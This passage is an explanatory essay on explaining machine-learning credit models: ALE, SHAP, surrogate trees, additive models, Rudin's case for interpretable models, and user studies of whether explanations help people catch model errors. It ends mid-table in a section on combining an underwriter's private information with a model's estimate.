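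If applicants start at very different levels of risk, their curves lie on top of each other and the pattern is hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues therefore subtract each curve's starting value, so that all begin at zero. Colouring the lines by a second input can then show what separates the groups. In their data on Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of homes was largely flat, but the model's predicted price rose with age in areas where homes had more rooms and fell in areas where they had fewer.

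Analysts can't inspect the individual curves for every input of a large model, so they need a way to choose which inputs to examine. In the lender's example, loan length would probably have a high permutation importance, because shuffling it changes many estimates by 8 points. When an input has high importance but a flat average curve, its individual curves are worth inspecting.

### Accumulated local effects

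Partial dependence and individual curves can also rely on unrealistic applicants. To find the average estimate for a £60,000 loan, the software sets every applicant's loan to that amount, including applicants who earn £12,000. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows this problem with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are nearly equal in all 200 training cases. The outcome is X₁ + X₂², so the true effect of X₁ is a straight line. A regression tree fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curve was much too high at small values of X₁ because it averaged in predictions for combinations of inputs that never occurred.

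Averaging the estimates only for people who actually asked for each loan size mixes in the effects of other inputs. Suppose the model adds 2 points of risk for every £10,000 borrowed and subtracts 1 point for every £10,000 of income. If people who borrow £10,000 more also earn £20,000 more, the two effects cancel and the chart is flat. An underwriter would wrongly conclude that the model ignores loan size.

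Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed, use real applicants and change each of them only slightly:

1. Divide the range of loan sizes into intervals with about equal numbers of applicants.
2. Run the model twice on each applicant, with the loan size at the bottom and then the top of his interval, and his other inputs unchanged.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the smallest loan size upwards, and shift the curve so that its average over all applicants is zero.

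As a formula:

ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, other inputs of i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other inputs of i) ] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to v, and the inner sum covers the nₖ applicants in interval k, which goes from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. Each applicant's income is the same in both runs, so it cancels, and the curve rises by the correct 2 points per £10,000. In Apley's simulation, the ALE curves were close to the true effects. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs two runs per applicant however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

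ALE doesn't solve the flat-average problem. If both income groups are equally common at every loan length, the rises and falls cancel within each interval, so the curve is as flat as before. Apley warns against interpreting single-input curves on their own when strong interactions are present, and therefore extends ALE to pairs of inputs.

### SHAP values over many applicants

The usual global summary of SHAP averages the sizes of each input's shares, which combines how strongly the input matters with how many people it affects. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 20 points to an estimate, but only 2 in 100 applicants have one. The average size of its share is then about 0.8 points, so it ranks below an input that moves everyone's estimate by 2 points. An underwriter assessing an applicant with a past bankruptcy would find the most important fact about him low in the ranking.

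*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) therefore recommends a plot with a dot for every person instead of one bar per input. The dots for bankruptcy would form a dense cluster near zero and a long, thin tail on the right. Another useful chart plots each applicant's share against the input's value. For loan length, it would show shares above and below zero at six years, where partial dependence shows only a flat line.

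These plots give an underwriter a normal range to compare a single case with. For example, years in the current job might usually contribute between −3 and +2 points, with longer service lowering the estimate. If the local explanation for one application attributes +9 points to a twelve-year job, both the size and the direction are unusual. The underwriter then has a reason to check the case, though the model could still be right, because the applicant may have a rare combination of inputs. The comparison works only if the global plot and the local explanation come from the same version of the model and use the same baseline.

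Grouping local explanations can reveal a segment that the overall average hides. The analyst clusters people by their SHAP shares instead of their raw inputs, which groups those whose estimates the model reached for similar reasons. A practical advantage is that the shares are all in points of risk, while the raw inputs are in pounds, years and counts. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) applied this method to 2,000 people in US census data and found distinct groups whose predicted incomes had similar explanations. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) uses it to map the different reasons why people receive similar predictions.

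For the lender, the length of an applicant's credit history might have an average share of only 1 point. Clustering could show that it adds 12 points for 4% of applicants, most of whom have recently moved to the country, and about half a point or less for everyone else. The cluster doesn't show whether those 12 points are justified, so the lender would have to compare the estimates with how such borrowers repaid.

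### Surrogate trees and rules

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that an analyst trains on a complex model's outputs instead of the borrowers' repayments. The analyst then checks it on applications it has not seen. If the model's output is an estimate, the usual measure of fidelity is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

where f is the model, g is the surrogate and f̄ is the model's average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the average.

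For yes-or-no recommendations, analysts often report how often the tree agrees with the model, which can overstate how well the tree explains it. If the model approves 85% of applicants, a tree that approves everybody agrees with it 85% of the time and explains nothing. A tree with 90% agreement still mispredicts the model's recommendation for 100 of every 1,000 applications, and these may be mostly borderline ones, where the underwriter most needs an accurate explanation. If the tree has a branch that refuses everyone with two missed payments, she might tell an applicant that two missed payments always lead to a refusal, when the model approves many such people if their debts are low. A lender should therefore measure fidelity separately for refusals and for estimates near the cut-off.

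A surrogate can also match a model's outputs well while relying on inputs the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In lending, a surrogate might split on postcode when the model uses only income. An underwriter would then look for a postcode rule that doesn't exist, though refusal rates would still differ between areas.

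*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) extends the idea of fidelity to charts. Selbæk and Hammer read each input's effect from its curve, add the effects up, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new cases. They prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary that treats each input separately. Whatever this summary misses comes from interactions between inputs, such as loan length and type of income. The proof doesn't hold for correlated inputs, and SHAP did best across their 13 real datasets. A lender could use this test to measure how much of its model's behavior a set of one-input charts leaves out.

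### Additive models

A generalised additive model has no interactions for the charts to miss, because it is a sum of one-input curves:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training determines the shape of each curve, which may bend or jump. Plotting the curves gives a global explanation with perfect fidelity, and reading off one applicant's values gives an exact local explanation. The best-known version is Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves with the same boosting technique that produces many opaque models.

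For a yes-or-no outcome, y is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of default. Suppose β₀ is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. One applicant's debt ratio adds 0.9, a missed payment adds 0.6, and a long time in his job subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.0, or a 27% risk, so the model recommends declining. If the missed payment turns out to be a clerical error and a clean record contributes 0, the total becomes −1.6 and the risk 17%. The underwriter can recalculate the model's exact answer herself, which she can't do with SHAP shares from a model with interactions.

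A purely additive model can't represent the lender's loan-length pattern. It would learn a flat curve, which would describe the model accurately, but the model would be worse because it missed the pattern. EBMs can include a few charts for pairs of inputs, which would be enough here. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate the data, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

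Near-duplicate features also make additive models easy to misread. The curves for payslip and tax-return income show exactly what the model computes, but an underwriter shouldn't read either one as the whole effect of income.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for a person to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

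Her best-known argument is that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation is wrong for one application in ten, and the underwriter can't tell which ones, she can't fully trust it for any of them.

This argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against the other methods. The software computes a partial dependence curve from the model's own outputs rather than by imitating the model, and the curve can be an accurate average even when that average is unhelpful. Rudin would prefer to call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That seems right, and the remaining disagreement is the more practical one of whether a summary is good enough for the decision.

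She also argues that black boxes make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). But this problem comes from having many inputs, so an additive model with 130 curves would have it too.

Her main example of an unnecessary black box is again COMPAS. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS had learned. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

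- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The comparison has limited relevance to modern machine learning. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The example shows that secrecy and the use of 130 factors did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it does not show that a short rule list can match a well-trained boosted model on loan data.

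*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, gives a more general reason to expect good interpretable models. Many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well. If this collection of models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it may well include one that people can understand. Interpretable models can also help analysts improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger gains.

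Interpretable models have costs of their own. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included in the list. Finding the best list is computationally hard, though CORELS did it in under a minute for the Florida data. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations lack analysts trained to build such models, and that companies can earn more from a secret model than from three published rules.

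According to Selbæk and Hammer's work, explaining a complex model with one-input charts leaves out the interactions between inputs, just as fitting an additive model does, but the complex model can still use those interactions to predict. A lender could therefore keep the accuracy and give its staff charts that are no less informative than an additive model's. But whenever the extra accuracy changes a recommendation, the charts don't show why. An underwriter would have to accept those cases on trust or investigate them by rerunning the model.

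Post-hoc explanations are just as contested in medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports widespread pessimism about them, with some critics calling them "fool's gold" because they make people feel they understand a model when they don't.

### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

If interpretable models were always as accurate as opaque ones, lenders would have little reason to explain a black box. On tabular data, which has rows and columns like a lender's files, the gap is often small. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with several opaque models on health survey data:

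| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| EBM (interpretable) | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8440 |

All the differences were well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. The study attributes differences in reported accuracy to target leakage, where some inputs give away the answer, rather than to the type of model. A lender would have this problem if its training data included a field that staff fill in only after a borrower defaults.

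Results from one health survey may not hold for lending. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its benchmark tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but no opaque models. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the most accurate. When the task was to choose between two classes, as in predicting default, no method was consistently the most accurate, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which would be. A lender that finds one interpretable method inaccurate should therefore try others before giving up on interpretable models.

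The strongest evidence for an accuracy gap comes from tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables and can then make predictions on a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026) also places foundation models at the top of its ranking. Both reports come from developers of such models or of software for them. Boosted trees are also opaque, so neither result directly measures how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. But if an EBM only matches boosted trees, it may now be a few points less accurate than the best available model on some data.

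For the lender, a gap of 2 to 4 points would mean 20 to 40 more correct recommendations in every 1,000, which could be worth a lot of money. If the gap were 0.1 points, as in the health survey, it would be hard to justify giving up a model that staff can read. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A lender can run that comparison on its own loans before choosing which kind of model to use.

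## Checking a recommendation for wrong inputs, unusual cases and model errors

An underwriter with a few minutes per application can't verify every field. If a file has 40 fields and clerks mistype 1% of entries, about a third of files contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), but most of these errors barely move the estimate. A local explanation shows her which fields did move it, and a global explanation shows what those fields normally do. With both, she can check a recommendation in five steps:

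1. Find the inputs with the largest shares, whether they raised or lowered the estimate.
2. Compare their recorded values with the source documents, such as payslips and the credit file.
3. Compare their shares with the usual range for other applicants.
4. Ask whether each input moved the estimate in the direction that lending experience suggests.
5. Ask whether the model learned from enough borrowers like this one.

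### A mistyped income

Suppose the lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 34% chance of default, so it recommends declining the application. As in the earlier SHAP example, the average estimate in the explanation is 10%, a missed payment adds 14 points and the debt ratio adds 10.

The underwriter finds the missed payment in the credit file, so that part is correct. Then she looks at the debt ratio of 3.0, which would mean the man pays his creditors three times his income every month. The file lists monthly debt payments of £1,260 and a monthly income of £420, but his payslip shows £4,200. A clerk left out a zero, and the true ratio is 1,260 / 4,200, or 0.30. She corrects the income and runs the model again. The new estimate is 20%, below the 25% cut-off, and the recommendation changes to approve.

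The debt ratio's share of 10 points might not have exposed the typo. If estimated risk levels off at high debt ratios, an applicant with a real ratio of 0.70 could get about the same share. Here, the recorded value itself looks absurd. Comparing shares is more useful when the value looks ordinary, as with the twelve-year job that raised an applicant's estimate by 9 points even though long service normally lowers it.

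She should correct the income and let the software recalculate the ratio. If a larger model uses both income and the debt ratio, one typo distorts both inputs, and the explanation divides the error's effect between them, so each share may look unremarkable.

### Why the estimate fell by 14 points

The debt ratio had a share of 10 points, but correcting it lowered the estimate by 14. The share consists of the 6 points that a high debt ratio adds alone and half of the 8 points that are added only when there is also a missed payment. Correcting the ratio removes this combination, so the estimate loses all 8 points as well as the 6.

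The missing 4 points turn up when the underwriter runs SHAP on the corrected file. Assume that a ratio of 0.30 is typical, so that knowing it leaves the estimate at 10% without the payment record and at 20% with it:

| | Before the correction | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Missed payment | +14 | +10 | −4 |
| Estimate for this applicant | 34 | 20 | −14 |

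The missed payment input was unchanged, but its share fell because it is no longer combined with a high debt ratio. If 0.30 were a better ratio than most applicants have, the estimate would have fallen by more than 14 points.

This matters if underwriters use shares to decide which errors to investigate. Suppose another applicant has an estimate of 37% and a debt ratio that may be wrong, with a share of 10 points. Subtracting the share leaves 27%, so it seems that he would be declined anyway. But if correcting the ratio lowers the estimate by 14 points, to 23%, he should get the loan.

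### Errors that the explanation doesn't point to

Attributions draw attention to inputs that moved the estimate away from the average. An error that keeps the estimate near the average is much harder to find this way. For example, an applicant's file may show no missed payments when he missed three under a previous surname. Most applicants have a clean record, so the missed-payments field gets a small attribution and the underwriter has no particular reason to check it.

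Errors can also favour the applicant. If the clerk had typed an income of £42,000 a month, the debt ratio would have been 0.03 and the model would probably have recommended approval. The debt ratio would then have a large negative share, which is why the first step includes inputs that lowered the estimate. A lender that relies on complaints will mostly hear about errors that led to refusals, because wrongly approved applicants don't complain.

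Some wrong values look normal. Swapping two digits turns £4,200 into £2,400 and gives a ratio of about 0.53, which many real applicants have. An underwriter can catch this error only by checking the payslip. A lender can estimate how many errors its underwriters miss by verifying every field in a random sample of files.

### Inputs that push the wrong way

Suppose the explanation shows that a high income raised an applicant's estimated risk by 4 points. This contradicts experience, but it doesn't prove the model wrong, because income's share of the estimate can be positive even if raising the income would lower the estimate. The underwriter can check by entering a slightly higher income and running the model again. If the estimate falls, the model responds sensibly to income for this applicant, at least near his current income.

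If the estimate rises, the model has learned something unexpected. It may be a chance pattern in the training data, or it may reflect the fact that high earners in his line of work live on commission and often have bad years. The underwriter can't tell which from one file, so the lender has to look at how similar borrowers repaid. Their records may show that the underwriter's experience misled her.

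### Data errors and rare but true cases

An extreme value can be correct. The applicant with an income of £420 might run a fruit farm and earn most of his money in the autumn. His debt ratio of 3.0 this month would then be correct, and changing his income to £4,200 would introduce an error. If the lender deleted such files from its training data as obvious errors, the model would be trained on even fewer people like him.

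The explanation can't show whether 420 is a typo or a true but rare value, because the model computes the same output either way. The evidence has to come from elsewhere. A typing error often differs from the real value by a factor of ten or by two swapped digits, and it tends to conflict with other fields. For example, someone living on £420 a month could hardly have paid £1,260 a month on time for three years. A true but rare value agrees with the documents. The farmer's bank statements show large deposits every October, which explain how he kept up his payments.

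| What the underwriter finds | What she does with the value | What she does with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict the value | Corrects it | Runs the model again |
| Documents confirm it, and the archive has many similar borrowers | Keeps it | Uses it as usual |
| Documents confirm it, and the archive has few similar borrowers | Keeps it | Gives it less weight and looks for other evidence |
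| Documents are missing | Asks the applicant | Waits |

Checking each field separately won't show whether the archive has similar borrowers. Suppose that among 10,000 old loans, 4% of borrowers earned over £8,000 a month and 9% were under 24. If age and income were unrelated, about 36 borrowers would have been both, but the archive contains three. A 22-year-old who earns £9,000 a month has no unusual value in any single field, yet his estimate mostly reflects what the model learned from older high earners and poorer young people. His SHAP shares add up as they do for any other borrower, so they don't reveal the problem. The lender's software could count the similar borrowers and display the number next to the estimate. A low count would mean that the lender has little evidence that the estimate is right, although it still could be.

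### A clear model and two strange apartments

People don't necessarily notice unusual cases, even when they can see exactly how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 1,250 people recruited online to price apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had help from a linear model that used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the rest had no model. Half of those with a model saw its coefficients, and for the other half it was a black box. The researchers built the two models to give identical predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so the groups with a model differed almost entirely in what they saw on the screen.

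After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom and, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper, ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The models therefore priced both apartments far too high.

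Anyone who saw the coefficients could work out that the three bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's price for a small apartment. Yet participants who saw them stayed closer to that inflated price than those with a black box (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected the coefficients to help. The average price in the four groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. On the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real selling price, people with a clear model made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model did better than those who had one.

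The model did improve people's estimates for the ten ordinary apartments. People without it were wrong by $331,000 on average, and people with it by $232,000 to $248,000. Those with the model would have done even better by copying its predictions. The clear display also taught people how the model worked. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions to within $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups, but this better understanding didn't help them correct the model.

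The same pattern appeared with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. Two further experiments suggest why. In one, participants priced all the apartments before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear display disappeared. In the other, some participants saw a warning that the strange apartments might be outliers. People with a clear model again did worse at correcting it, but only without the warning.

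Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. That fits the results well, though the researchers did not measure attention directly. The participants were also laypeople, and the key result comes from a single invented apartment with no true price. A professional valuer might have noticed that the third bathroom was odd. Still, the experiments are a good reason for an underwriter to ask whether a case is unusual before she studies the explanation, and for the software to flag strange combinations.

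### Heatmaps at Siemens and in radiology

The most encouraging evidence comes from people doing tasks close to their normal jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with factory workers and another with radiologists. In each, all participants received the same AI scores for the images, and about half, chosen at random, also received heatmaps. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the heatmaps.

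The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The researchers invited all 56 workers available on the shift and excluded those who ran out of time or approved everything, which left 48. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The AI had learned only from images of faultless boards, and its score measured how closely a new board resembled them. The heatmap coloured the places where the board looked different. Both groups also had a reference image of a faultless board.

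In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The heatmap in this experiment came from Grad-CAM.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective items that people caught and the share of good items that they passed, so that no one could score well by approving everything. The table also gives f, the share of correct advice that people followed, and o, the share of wrong advice that they overruled.

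| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed (f) | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled (o) | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer with the heatmap. The workers caught more of the AI's mistakes, but the radiologists' accuracy rose even though they caught slightly fewer.

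The team accuracy formula, T = p·f + (1 − p)·o, gives the answer. According to the error counts that Senoner and colleagues report, the AI was right on 195 of the 200 boards (p = 0.975) and on 45 of the 50 X-rays (p = 0.90). The change in T has one part from following right advice and one from overruling wrong advice:

| | Workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| T with the score only | 93.3% | 70.9% |
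| T with the heatmap | 98.6% | 79.0% |
| Gain from following right advice, p × change in f | +5.0 points | +8.7 points |
| Gain from overruling wrong advice, (1 − p) × change in o | +0.3 points | −0.7 points |

Almost all of the improvement in both experiments came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. The workers also caught more of the AI's errors, but it made so few that this added only 0.3 points. The radiologists did slightly worse when the AI's advice was wrong, but this had little effect compared with their large gain when it was right.

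The radiologists improved by raising fewer false alarms. Their balanced accuracy implies that those with only the score reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays, and those with the heatmap on about 10. The AI did so on three. Both groups' plain accuracy was therefore much lower than the AI's 90%. But they found 90% of the lesions, while the AI found only five of the seven. Missing a lesion is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, and balanced accuracy partly reflects this. Radiologists with the heatmap had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI, at 83.8% against 82.2%.

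At Siemens, 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone. They still made about three mistakes each, and about two of these were approving a defective board. The AI must have correctly flagged nearly all of those boards, because the workers overruled almost all of its wrong advice. A factory might want a second inspection whenever a worker approves a flagged board.

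The results on catching errors come from very few images. The AI made five mistakes in each experiment, and every participant saw the same five. Radiologists who saw only the score overruled 2.9 of them on average, and those who saw the heatmap overruled 2.5. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, and with five other X-rays it could easily have been reversed. The difference between the workers was statistically significant but amounted to only half a board per person. Defects and lesions appeared in 14% of the images, which is more often than in normal work, but this was true for both groups.

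Heatmaps have had mixed results in other studies. Romy Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, also called saliency maps. Heatmaps sometimes improved performance, but studies that found no effect or even harm were common. They helped people judge the image itself, as the radiologists did, mostly when the AI was right, and helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, mostly when it was wrong. The radiologists' results fit this pattern, but the workers' results are better than it would suggest.

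### Can the person verify the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such mixed results arise because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out, for example, a person can check the claim by following a line drawn through the maze to see whether it crosses a wall. They could not check it from a list of the maze features that influenced the AI.

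The Siemens experiment supports this view. A worker who sees a bright spot on the heatmap can check the same place on the reference image to see whether a component is missing. This takes little expertise. When the researchers repeated the task with untrained people online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they had raised the workers'. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. The apartment study also supports this view, because knowing that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom doesn't let anyone verify a selling price.

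The radiologists' results count against the claim, however, if "helps" means that decisions improve, because their decisions improved even though they were no better at catching wrong advice. An explanation that merely persuades people to agree with a fairly accurate AI will raise their accuracy, even if they can't verify anything. The claim is better supported if "helps" means that people catch more of the AI's mistakes. But the two experiments differ in profession, type of image, heatmap method and the AI's accuracy, so they can't show that verifiability made the difference.

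In lending, nobody can verify the model's prediction when it's needed, because the applicant hasn't yet repaid or defaulted. The underwriter can verify only the inputs and how the model responds when she changes them. On this view, an explanation should help her find a mistyped income, as it did for the man with the 34% estimate, but she shouldn't expect it to help much when the inputs are correct and the model estimates 20% instead of 30%.

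### When the explanation replaces the check

Even an explanation that makes checking easy may lead people to check less. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2024) reports an experiment that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants looked for faulty bars and knew how the AI had classified each tray. In half of the experiment, they also saw highlights justifying the classification. The highlights helped when they marked the real fault. When they marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, participants made more errors, and eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the tray.

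Hospital staff showed a similar shift of attention. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. Sixteen people, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, wore eye-tracking glasses while they considered six suggestions with explanations and six without. Each explanation was a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The same screen showed the plan and the number of nurses on each shift, so participants could easily check whether the phrase was true.

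With explanations, participants spent more of their viewing time on the suggestions (a median of 23.7%, compared with 18.8% without explanations) and less on the shift plan (63.5%, compared with 71.2%). They accepted almost the same number of suggestions (4.50 out of 6, compared with 4.44) and were about equally confident in their decisions. Most interview comments about the explanations were positive. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations had replaced checking and served mainly as reassurance.

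That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. Explanations add text to the screen, and people who read it will spend a smaller share of their time on everything else. On average, participants looked at the plan for about 20 seconds less, but the researchers don't treat the changes in absolute time as reliable. Three of the 16 participants never noticed the explanations. Looking at the plan less would also be harmless if the explanations had answered the planners' questions. The number of suggestions the planners accepted doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones.

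"Two missed payments" is a good reason to decline a loan, and an underwriter who reads it may feel they have already checked the credit file. The lender wouldn't see this problem in how often underwriters accept the AI's recommendations, since that rate hardly changed in the nurse study. It could instead record how often underwriters open the source documents before and after it adds explanations to the screen, and plant a few known errors in test files to see who finds them.

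## Adding facts the model lacks and overriding its recommendation

A file can be free of errors and still leave out something important. Suppose the applicant whose high debt ratio and missed payment gave him an estimate of 34% has both entries recorded correctly. He tells the underwriter that he missed the payment while he was in hospital after a car accident. The missed payment is now a weaker sign of trouble than it would be in most files. The hospital stay is private information, a relevant fact that she knows and the model lacks. If she approves the loan because of it, she overrides the recommendation.

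A person who is less accurate than the model can still improve a decision, mainly because they may know something the model doesn't. Suppose the model makes the right yes-or-no decision on 900 of 1,000 applications, and the underwriter, working alone, does so on 800. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the model is right in 100 more of these disagreements than she is. If she overrules it every time they disagree, only 800 of the final decisions will be right.

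Suppose that in 50 of the files she knows a fact that the model lacks and that settles the case, and that the model is wrong on 25 of them. If she decides those 50 using those facts and follows the model on the other 950, the team gets 925 right. She can do this without reading files any better than before, as long as she knows which 50 they are.

An experiment with professional radiologists suggests that facts the model lacks are valuable. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether the radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received contextual information. The contextual information improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not uniformly improve them.

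### Counting each fact once

Whether a fact justifies an override depends on what the model already knows. Say the average applicant has a 10% risk of default, which is odds of 1 to 9. The model gives one applicant 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, because he missed a payment. The missed payment has therefore multiplied his odds by 2.25. The underwriter reads the file herself, notices the same missed payment and also arrives at 20%. If she treats the two estimates as separate warnings, she multiplies the odds twice:

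1/9 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625, or a risk of 36%

That is above the lender's 25% cut-off, so she declines. But there was only one missed payment, and the right estimate is still 20%.

The same sum would be correct if her own 20% came from a different source. She might have seen a letter from the applicant's employer announcing redundancies, while the model has no information about employers. If the letter and the missed payment are unrelated, both among people who default and among people who repay, his risk really is 36%, and she would be wrong to leave the letter out.

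An explanation helps her tell these situations apart by showing which variables the model used. A list of the top five reasons isn't enough, because the model may also use fields that had too little influence to make the list. She needs the complete list of inputs, which the lender can give her once, since it is the same for every applicant. Even with that list, she could count the same risk twice. The model may have no field for redundancies but use the applicant's postcode, and if the employer has been shrinking for years, the model may already rate people in that town as riskier. She should count only the information in the letter that the inputs don't already reflect.

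Researchers call the double counting correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to work out when it does enough damage that people would be better off without the AI. They start from the value of the AI's information to someone who already knows something:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

H is what the person knows, and A is the AI's output. The value v(A | H) is how much a perfect decision-maker who already knows H could reduce the expected loss from mistakes by also using A. People lose value when they combine H and A badly, and Amin and colleagues call this loss the behavioral penalty. The AI makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than v(A | H). In the missed-payment example, v(A | H) was zero because the underwriter had already seen everything the model used, and the penalty was the loss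 from refusing a good loan.

The results depend on overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. When overlap is low, the AI helps even people who ignore the overlap. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When it is high, assistance is never best, because the person does better alone if the AI is weak and the AI does better alone if it is strong. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people keep ignoring the overlap.

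This is theory, and it assumes one particular mistake, but it suggests that underwriters have little to add if they only reread the model's inputs, and more if they interview applicants or call employers.

Radiologists ignored the overlap between their own information and the AI's, and also gave the AI's information too little weight, according to the radiology researchers' 2023 abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reached a similar conclusion for fact-checking, where people responded too weakly to the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they distrusted the AI.

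### How far to move the estimate

The underwriter also has to decide how much a private fact is worth. Suppose that from the file alone, before she hears about the hospital, she would put the man's risk at 24%, against the model's 34%. The private fact changes his risk by c percentage points. If the model reads the shared facts better than she does, the sound estimate is

34 + c

Many people instead form their own complete estimate, 24 + c, and average it with the model's. With equal weights, this gives

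17 + (24 + c)/2

| What she knows | c | Sound estimate | Equal averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
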